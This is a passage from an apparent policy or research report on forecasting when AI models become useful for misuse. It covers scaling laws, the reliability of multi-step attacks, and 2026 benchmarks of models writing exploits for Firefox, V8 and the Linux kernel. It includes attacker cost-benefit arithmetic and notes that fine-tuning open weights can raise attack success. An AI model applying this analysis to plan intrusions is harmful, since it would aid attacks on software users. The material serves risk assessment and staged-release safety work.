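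Scores on multiple-choice questions can also jump, even though the answer doesn't have several parts that must all be right. A common scoring rule gives a full mark if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, a rise from 49% to 51% in the probability of the correct one changes the mark from 0 to 1.

### The tests of the critique

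Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size when they required an exact answer, but the same outputs improved steadily with model size when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer.

They then tested the models on more questions while keeping the strict scoring. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, consistent with *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. This is their most persuasive result on arithmetic because it doesn't depend on replacing the task with an easier one.

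They also examined BIG-Bench, a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match with the correct text and multiple choice. That percentage would be less striking if most BIG-Bench results used those two rules anyway. In a more direct test, jumps in LaMDA's scores on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

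Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images. One set of networks learned to reproduce photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted a photograph as reproduced only if the error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

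Despite their paper's broad title, Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that earlier reports of emergence are probably a mirage, and explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact-match scoring might hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to random, but they could not tell from the loss at what scale the scores would begin to rise.

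### Jumps that survive smoother scores

Partial credit can give a high score to a badly wrong answer. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when asked for 4237 + 5487. The correct answer is 9724, so the model has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. Wei similarly argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, not a near miss. In Wei's view, a smoother score matters if it lets researchers predict the strict one, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Later evidence is more encouraging, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment in which smooth scores made several strict benchmarks more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the compute.

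Other researchers have replied that performance can change abruptly even when it is scored on a continuous scale. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tracked their performance on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all exam questions or mathematical word problems, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters stayed at chance until their loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

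Du and colleagues scored the exam questions again using the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, and the turning point remained. They also explain why a smooth score can mislead. On a question with four options, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is better. A model's score could therefore improve steadily from 1.5 to 0.75 without the model learning anything about the questions.

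Scores climbed gradually once the loss was low enough, so the curve bends rather than jumping vertically. The bend is still a problem for a developer, who would estimate a rate of improvement of zero from models with a loss above 2.2. The developer can use the loss to tell whether a model with a flat score is getting closer to the bend, but the 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

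A model's size was a poor predictor of which side of the bend it was on. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so a small model trained on more text can acquire an ability that a larger one lacks.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer chance as another explanation. They trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained distinct under a smooth score, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

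They found a similar split in a real language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, randomised the last layers of each, and continued training them on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 copies of a version three times as large scored around 25% or more. These experiments used small or partly retrained networks, so they do not show how often full training runs of the largest models split in this way.

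If identical training runs can produce models with different abilities, one model per size is a small sample. A developer might train one small model that fails at a harmful task, even though a fifth of identical runs would have produced a model that succeeds. The same could be true of fine-tuning, which outsiders can repeat cheaply once the weights are open. If each fine-tuning run had an independent 20% chance of producing the harmful skill, a developer that tried once would probably fail, but someone who tried ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

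The evidence supports neither side completely. In a study described in a survey by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found uneven curves but no sharp transitions. Pooling many model families could, however, blur jumps that occur at different sizes. The survey also describes work by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on invented biographies and found abrupt transitions as model size increased, even when they measured loss. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), overall training loss fell smoothly while individual points of grammar improved at different times, whether the score was smooth or strict. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all.

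### What the critique changes for misuse

The critique assumes that a model's skill at each small step improves smoothly. This is a reasonable first guess for misuse, but Du and colleagues found turning points, which is a reason to check the assumption for each kind of step. If a small model still performs at chance on a step, its results show no trend to extrapolate to a larger model.

The next premise is that the task requires every step to be right. This fits quality-gated misuse such as an intrusion, where failure at any step can end the attack. The table shows the chance of completing a 20-step task if each step has the same independent chance of success.

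| Reliability of each step | Average number of successful steps out of 20 | Chance that all 20 succeed | Attempts needed per success, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% | 87 |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 8 |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 3 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 1.2 |

The critique then infers that the jump is an artefact, because a score with partial credit would show steady improvement. That inference doesn't apply to quality-gated misuse. The second column fairly describes the model's progress, but the attacker's payoff depends on the third, since completing 16 of an intrusion's 20 steps earns nothing. Researchers can choose whether to give partial credit on an arithmetic test, but such an attack succeeds only if every step does, so changing the score doesn't remove the threshold.

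Boaz Barak makes the same point in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) with the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak adds that many real tasks require success at a series of hurdles.

For misuse that depends on volume, however, the critique is largely right. If 19 of 20 spam messages are usable, the spammer gets nearly the full benefit, so the number of usable messages is the accurate score. A test that gave credit only for a perfect batch of 20 would create an artificial threshold.

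Criminals' adoption of a model can jump much as multiple-choice scores do, because a small improvement can reverse their decisions about whether to use it. The rise in the number of users is also real, even though the model has improved only slightly.

The critique doesn't remove the threshold, but it is another reason to measure how reliably smaller models complete individual steps, which developers can do using records of failed attempts. A developer that found 80% reliability per step would know that a model with 90% reliability could complete a 20-step attack about ten times as often. The developer would still need to forecast how reliable the next model will be.

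The measurements have to be precise because the formula magnifies errors. Suppose a developer tests 100 steps and 90 succeed. The true reliability could plausibly be from 84% to 96%, which puts the chance of completing all 20 steps between 3% and 43%. If 900 of 1,000 tests succeed, the range narrows to between 8% and 18%.

If an attacker can retry the whole attack, the reliability a model needs to be useful depends on the cost of each attempt. If success is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $20, the attacker breaks even at a 2% success rate, which requires about 82% reliability per step. If each attempt costs $500, perhaps because a failure exposes equipment that the attacker must replace, the attacker needs a 50% success rate and about 97% reliability per step. A developer therefore needs to estimate what attempts cost as well as what the model can do.

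### When steps are not independent

The formula *p*<sup>*L*</sup> assumes that steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is false even for tokens, but they keep the assumption because the result resembles the reported jumps. This resemblance is enough to explain the shape of a curve, but a developer estimating the chance of a successful attack needs the number to be roughly right.

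Averaging reliability over steps can hide a step that usually fails. If 19 steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 5% of the time, average reliability is 94%, and the formula predicts that 31% of attempts will succeed, when only 4% will. The formula can also predict too few successes. If a model completes every step against the 36% of targets whose software it understands, and none against the rest, its average reliability is 36%. The formula then predicts almost no successes, but the model succeeds against 36% of targets. An attacker who can choose targets would succeed more often.

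Records of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, suggest that one mistake makes further failure more likely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents reusing an early error, such as a wrong column in a table, as though it were correct. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the independence of errors a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It finds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, for reasons researchers cannot yet reliably predict.

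Success rates on long tasks also don't fall as simply as they would if failures were independent. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would take. An agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were only a sixth to a quarter as long.

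According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, but results pooled from many tasks can't establish this. If an agent fails quickly at hard tasks and rarely at easy ones, mostly easy tasks survive into the later minutes, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate within each task never changes. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeated runs of the same task. Under either explanation, applying the failure rate on short tasks to long ones would make the long ones look harder than they are.

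Retrying a single step matters more than retrying the whole attack, provided the agent notices its mistake, but small open models often don't. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, made errors in 79% of its runs on one benchmark and 96% on another. It later corrected only about 19% of its faulty steps, and it corrected all its errors in 14% of the runs that contained any.

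Suppose that each step of the 20-step task succeeds 80% of the time on the first attempt. An agent that repairs 19% of its failures raises its effective reliability to 84% and its chance of finishing from 1% to about 3%. An agent that repairs 80% of its failures has an effective reliability of 96% and a 44% chance of finishing. A developer that tested only first attempts would see no difference between the two. Some of the ability to repair failures may also come from outside the model, since an attacker can add a program that checks whether each command worked.

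*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar result with a simple model in which an agent makes an error, then either recovers or eventually fails. In this model, whether the agent survives a long run depends mainly on how often it recovers.

Testing parts of a task separately can also give false confidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a study in which Phuong and colleagues divided a task into four milestones and ran the agent ten times from the start of each. Two early Gemini models failed every time. Multiplying the milestone estimates gave an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task. Ten failures at the whole task would have been compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, so most of the apparent certainty came from the multiplication. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites research by Højmark and colleagues in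 which milestone estimates could be lower than the success rate on the full task.

Results for the whole task can also mislead. In the security tests of *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information it had gathered earlier because it had usually failed to reach the point where there was any to reuse. A developer could easily mistake that for a missing skill, though a small improvement in the earlier steps would have shown whether the model had it.

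One way to check the formula is to test short chains of steps, which succeed often enough to measure. With 80% reliability and independent steps, a chain of five should succeed 33% of the time. If it succeeds 45% of the time, either success at one step makes success at later steps more likely or the model is recovering from errors. Four such chains in a row would then succeed about 4% of the time instead of 1%, so the developer's estimate for the full attack would have been too low.

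## Forecasting larger models from smaller ones

A developer that knows how reliably its small model completes each step of an attack still has to forecast how reliably the next model will. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. Researchers train several small models in the same way, fit the formula to their results and extend the curve to a larger model. This method predicts loss on ordinary text well, but it is less accurate for scores on particular tasks, partly because a family of open models usually comes in only three to five sizes, too few to determine the shape of the curve.

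In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) overcame this shortage by pooling public models from many developers. An observational scaling law uses a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks as the measure of its scale to predict its score on a harder task.

### How an observational scaling law works

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 models in 21 families, ranging from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. They used eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, common sense, truthfulness, math word problems, programming and understanding of several languages.

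Models that do well on one of the eight benchmarks tend to do well on the others. The researchers therefore reduced the scores with principal component analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. One sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised mathematics and coding, and a third that mainly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97%.

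These sums behave like a measure of scale. Within most model families, the main sum rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though families differ in how much compute they need to reach a given value.

The last step fits an S-shaped curve from the three sums, *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub> and *S*<sub>3</sub>, to accuracy on the target task:

accuracy = *f* + (1 − *f*) / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), where *x* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*S*<sub>2</sub> + *β*<sub>3</sub>*S*<sub>3</sub> + *α*.

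Here *f* is the lowest score a model can get, which was zero for most tasks, and the *β*s and *α* come from the fit. To make the result easier to read, the researchers converted *x* into the compute a Meta Llama 2 model would need to perform equally well. For answering questions in Persian, their published equation is *x* = 2.32 × log<sub>10</sub>(*C*) − 8.43, where *C* is that compute in units of 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The equation gives these forecasts.

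| Equivalent Llama 2 compute (operations) | *x* | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters) | −3.97 | 2% |
| 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> (Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters) | −1.65 | 16% |
| 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.67 | 66% |
| 8.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.99 | 95% |

Each row adds the same amount to *x*, but accuracy rises by 14 points, then 50, then 29. A developer who saw only the 2% might conclude that its models could not do the task, but the fitted curve predicts that a model a hundred times further along would get two thirds of the questions right.

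### How well the forecasts did

The researchers fitted their curves on the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the 30 trained with more. The predictions were close on all four tasks they tried that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. On another of Wei's tasks, writing words in the phonetic alphabet, they predicted the general rise in scores but not its exact shape, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

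The limit on compute did not guarantee that the 47 models were weak. They included Qwen1.5-4B, which scored 57% on general knowledge, against 44% for the smallest Llama 2. On the arithmetic tasks, so many of the 47 were nearly perfect that the forecast would have been trivial. For these tasks, the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter and dropped mathematical word problems from the benchmarks. They also repeated the test with different cutoffs, sometimes separating models by their accuracy on the task itself. In seven of eight such comparisons, forecasts based on benchmarks had much lower error overall than those based on training compute or model size.

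Compute and size were poor predictors because some developers get much more ability than others from the same amount of either. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, scored 31% on a test of general knowledge. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, scored 58% using about a seventeenth of the training compute, not counting the compute used to generate its synthetic training text. Compute is also no help when a developer keeps it secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

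The researchers could still make forecasts for GPT-4 because its benchmark scores were public. They used two collections of agent tasks, left out the top tenth of models, and used the rest to predict GPT-4's scores on both collections and Claude 2's on one. The predictions were close, even though the weaker models trailed by more than 10 points, and they relied heavily on programming ability. But the test covered only two strong models. When the researchers held out the top fifth on one collection, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer worried about misuse.

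The best evidence comes from models that did not exist when the researchers made their forecasts. They published their equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the four emergent tasks held up. The forecasts for mathematical word problems answered without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off, though still better than forecasts based on compute. Nobody could have adjusted the equations to fit these models, but four months is a short time for training methods to change.

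The method suits a developer with only a few models of its own, because it can also use other developers' models. When Ruan and colleagues fitted curves within a single family, they usually needed at least five models, and even then each of the two families they tried gave accurate forecasts on one task and poor ones on another. Using other developers' models takes little testing, since 12 well-chosen models gave almost the same curves as all 47, though 12 chosen at random did much worse.

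### When the small models score nothing

The forecasts for emergent tasks depended on some of the weaker models scoring slightly above the floor. Where very few did, as with the Persian questions, the range of plausible forecasts could be wide. For misuse that requires output of a certain quality, a developer often has no models above the floor, because the small model never completes the task.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get a signal from such models by giving them help. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each word, and measure how accuracy rises as the help increases. They then fit one curve to model scale and help together. Leaving out its floor and ceiling, the curve is

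accuracy = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), where *x* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*C* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*H* + *β*<sub>3</sub>,

*C* is the logarithm of compute or model size, and *H* is the amount of help. The forecast for a larger model is the value of the curve at *H* = 0.

On this curve, help can substitute for scale. If *β*<sub>1</sub> is 2 for each tenfold increase in compute and *β*<sub>2</sub> is 4 for a complete solution, then seeing half of a solution has the same effect on a model's score as ten times the compute. So if a small model scores 12% when it sees half of each solution, a model with ten times its compute should score about 12% with no help.

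The researchers tested this on Delphi, a family of open models trained with one recipe across a wide range of compute. The largest model scored 25.9% on mathematical word problems. Fitted only to models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less, the curve with hints came within 3 points of that score, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Ordinary forecasts can be very inaccurate when the small models all score near zero. The worst one, based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that a 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

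The low error on Delphi came from averaging several training runs at most sizes. With a single run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The higher figure is more relevant to staged release, because a developer releasing a family of models normally has only one model of each size.

Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried hints on safety tests. They suggest that for agents, a hint could be a replay of part of a successful run, which the model then has to finish. For example, a developer could start its small model halfway through a simulated intrusion and measure how often it finishes. The scores would be useful even without a forecast, because a skilled attacker who does the difficult steps is also giving the model a hint.

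Fine-tuning small models can also help forecast what larger ones will be able to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on the task they wanted to forecast, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. Their formula uses only small models to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Since anyone can fine-tune open weights, the experiment also measures what outsiders could already get out of the small model.

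### Why single tasks are hard to forecast

Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on any one of them. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a reliable relation between loss and average task performance, but left individual tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined that study's 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. A developer worried about misuse usually cares about one harmful task, so it can't rely on a forecast of the average.

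Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Scores on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell as models got larger in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too alike, while a study with a wider range of models found one. A developer with two or three models of similar ability could also see flat scores and wrongly conclude that there is no trend.

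Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which predictability disappears in multiple-choice tests. They measured how closely results on each question tracked training compute, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the probability that a model gave the correct answer, out of everything it might have written, tracked compute closely on about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared only the probabilities of the listed options, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the relation further.

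Forecasting a larger model's score on a multiple-choice test requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one, because larger models also become more likely to write the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and the only wrong option 0.5%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 6%. The correct option has become four times as likely, but the larger model picks the wrong one. This problem affects multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, but not tests in which a model has to produce a working program.

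More flexible methods reduce the error but don't eliminate it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past scores of public models instead of assuming an S-shaped curve. Its forecasts for 66 tasks were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual formula. The average error can be small even when the errors on a few tasks are large, so a developer would need to know whether the harmful task was one of those.

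### When training methods change

Anyone who forecasts from a curve fitted to past models assumes that future models will resemble them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether such curves hold for later models, using about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models still described the next period's.

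Mathematics was the clear exception. They estimate that the best score to expect from a 13-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Models that had gone through only pretraining were already close to the top of the range on the knowledge test but far below it on mathematics, so post-training seems to explain much of the difference. A developer who thoroughly tested a 13-billion-parameter model in 2022 could still have badly misjudged what a model of that size would do four years later.

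Observational scaling laws account for some of these changes, because better post-training also raises the benchmark scores they start from. But their forecasts will be too low if post-training improves the target skill more than it improves those scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a similar problem. It forecasts newer models' abilities by having judges compare pairs of transcripts from tests that models have largely solved. Its forecasts were too low for the mathematical ability of early-2025 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

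Ruan and colleagues also left out fine-tuning and methods that use a lot of computing power on each answer. Anyone with the weights can use both, so a forecast for the model as released could underestimate how well it performs for attackers.

Forecasts over time face the same risk. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and finds that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The paper warns that its simple extrapolation could fail if the causes of progress change again, for instance if AI speeds up AI research.

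### Warnings during training

Researchers can also try to forecast when an ability will appear within a single training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random seed. Each learned to continue a sequence that it had seen earlier in the same text, but first developed a simpler mechanism that looks back at the previous word. The time at which this mechanism appeared almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the full ability, with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. Training loss predicted the order just as well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

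The precursor can give false alarms. Howe built an artificial language in which the simpler mechanism was useful on its own, then trained ten models that could not acquire the full ability. The precursor appeared in all ten. Requiring a slight improvement in the model's behaviour as well removed the false alarms. The method works only for abilities whose precursor is already known, so a developer that wanted early warning of exploit writing would first have to identify its precursor. It also works only within a single training run, so it cannot predict how large a model must be to acquire an ability.

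Forecasts from small models can also be wrong if developers have not tuned those models well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws for training loss hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after a long search for good training settings. They could see no law after trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but the law they fitted after trying 256 was accurate. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. Forecasts from a poorly tuned small model may therefore underestimate how much larger models in the same family will improve.

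Even well-tuned models supported forecasts only over a limited range. Scaling laws fitted to separate samples of the same small models agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because small errors grew. The link between loss and ability also depends on keeping the training data the same, so a developer that changes its data between stages can't assume that two models with equal loss will have equal abilities.

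### Forecasts of cyber and biology capability

Few researchers have published tested forecasts of dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* comes closest, forecasting capabilities in science, mathematics, coding and cyber about half a year ahead. Its predictions were strongest in coding and cyber, and they did not get worse for models more capable than those used to calibrate the method. However, the cyber record starts only in late 2025, because too few earlier models had test results. The cyber forecasts are also limited to benchmark scores, which are easier to achieve than success against a defended network.

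Ruan and colleagues' results on agents are consistent with this, since scores on programming tests predicted well how models performed on tasks with many actions. A simulated intrusion is such a task, so a model's ordinary coding scores may give some warning even when it has never completed an intrusion.

Cost limits how well researchers can check these forecasts on the most realistic tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a leading model on the simulated networks of Britain's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000. Ten attempts would cost up to $50,000, and even if all ten failed, the model could still have a substantial success rate.

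Misuse in biology is harder to forecast, because the outcome that matters depends on what a person does in a laboratory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions work by Jones and colleagues on forecasting safety-related behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. That work forecasts what a model will write rather than what a novice could do with its help.

### From capability to harm

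Forecasting the next model's score answers only part of the question that a staged release is supposed to answer. In the earlier example, an uneventful stage at 120 left a 33% risk that a next model at 140 would be past the usefulness threshold, and a 78% risk for one at 180. Knowing whether to expect 140 or 180 therefore changes the risk estimate by 45 percentage points, far more than the uneventful stage did. But a developer could predict a score of 140 exactly and still not know whether a model at 140 is useful to a criminal, because the forecast doesn't show where the threshold is.

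*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to fill this gap by training a statistical model on past trials that measured how much AI models help people do harm. The statistical model would use a new version's benchmark scores to estimate how much help it would give. Such trials can take months, too long to repeat for every release, so developers would run new ones as spot checks or when the estimate passes a set limit. Biology and cyber would need separate predictors, perhaps using biology exams for one and tests of exploit writing for the other.

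This is a sensible plan for minor updates, where the new model resembles the ones in the trials. It is riskier for a large jump in capability, because a forecasting model trained only on cases where AI gave little help would have no data on where the help begins. Forecasts from small models that score zero have the same problem.

Even a perfect forecast of usefulness would leave adoption and harm uncertain. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that its next model will succeed in 10% of attacks, up from 5%. If the same attackers make the same number of attempts on similar targets, harm doubles. If the higher rate makes attacks profitable for ten times as many people, harm rises twentyfold. If defenders use the waiting period to halve the success rate, harm doesn't change. If another open model already succeeds 10% of the time, the release adds very little harm.

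These other quantities are also much harder to fit a curve to. Ruan and colleagues had eight comparable scores for each of 77 models, and could check their forecasts within months. For harm, a developer gets only one observation per release, which may miss most of the misuse, and the next release faces different defences and competing models. Attackers and defenders also react to forecasts. If a published warning says the next model will find a certain kind of flaw, software companies may fix those flaws first, and the forecast of harm would be wrong even though the forecast of capability was right.

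## Cases where usefulness jumped between model generations

In 2026 researchers recorded several sudden improvements in AI models' hacking ability, of a kind that forecasts from weaker models tend to miss. Hacking is a good field for studying such jumps because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and researchers can test successive models on the same flaws in real software. The strongest models in these tests had private weights, but the testers mostly switched off the safeguards that block harmful requests, so the results are a fair guide to what an attacker could do with equally capable models whose weights were public.

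### The Firefox tests

In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find security flaws in the Firefox web browser, then asked it to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of the software. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the new model produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

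The two tests were run differently. The first was an experiment that Anthropic later turned into a benchmark for Mythos, so dividing 181 by two does not give a ratio of success rates. Many of the 181 successful attempts may also have used the same flaw. In both tests, the target imitated one part of Firefox without the sandbox, a barrier that normally confines an attacker who has broken into that part.

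In a later test that treated every model alike, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*) gave six Claude models the published fixes for 18 Firefox flaws. The models had to work out from each fix how to crash the unfixed program, then turn the crash into an exploit. Opus 4.6 produced one exploit and Mythos produced eight, a much smaller gap than in the first comparison but still a large one. Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6 and was released publicly, produced two.

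An exploit for a known flaw is more useful the sooner it is ready, because it stops working once people install the fix. For these Firefox flaws, the median gap between the fix becoming visible in the source code and reaching users was 19 days. Mythos produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. A model that took a month would have been of little use against Firefox users who update promptly.

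### Two outside benchmarks

Academic researchers published two harder tests in May 2026. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that into a working exploit. The researchers first switched off the standard defences that make flaws hard to exploit. Each model then retried, with the defences switched on, the tasks it had solved.

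| Model | Exploits with defences off | Exploits with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (open weights) | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |

With defences off, Mythos solved about ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6. The comparison slightly favours Mythos because only Mythos had an extra file of instructions. The tenfold figure also counts only exploits of the intended flaw, but the models often broke in through a different one. When Wang and colleagues counted those cases too, the totals were 36 for Opus 4.6 and 226 for Mythos. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so this sixfold difference is probably the better measure of usefulness.

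The tests with defences on are closer to what an attacker would face. Four models that scored between 4 and 15 with defences off all scored zero with them on, so a developer testing only against defended software would have seen no difference between them. GPT-5.5 solved a little over twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with defences off, but seven times as many with defences on. How sudden an improvement looks therefore depends partly on how well the target is defended.

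Newer models did not always score higher. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 (7 versus 15), at much lower cost, because it often concluded early that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped. A low score like this may reflect how long a model keeps trying. Someone with the weights could fine-tune the model to persist, so the drop would be poor evidence that the newer model was safer.

The second benchmark, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), measures how far a model gets even when it fails. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, with the engine's defences switched on. For each flaw, a model received the fix and had three runs of up to 300 rounds each. A program checked which of 16 intermediate goals, grouped into five tiers, the model had reached. The table counts the flaws on which selected models reached each tier above the lowest, in the main version of the test.

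| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained limited control inside the engine | Got past the engine's sandbox | Ran code of its own choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 (open weights) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

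The last column shows the outcome an attacker wants. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos fully succeeded on 18 flaws in the main version of the test and on 16 in a second version that prompted models to keep going. It fully succeeded on 21 of 41 flaws in at least one version. No other model fully succeeded on any flaw with the standard set-up, though GPT-5.5 did on one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool instead.

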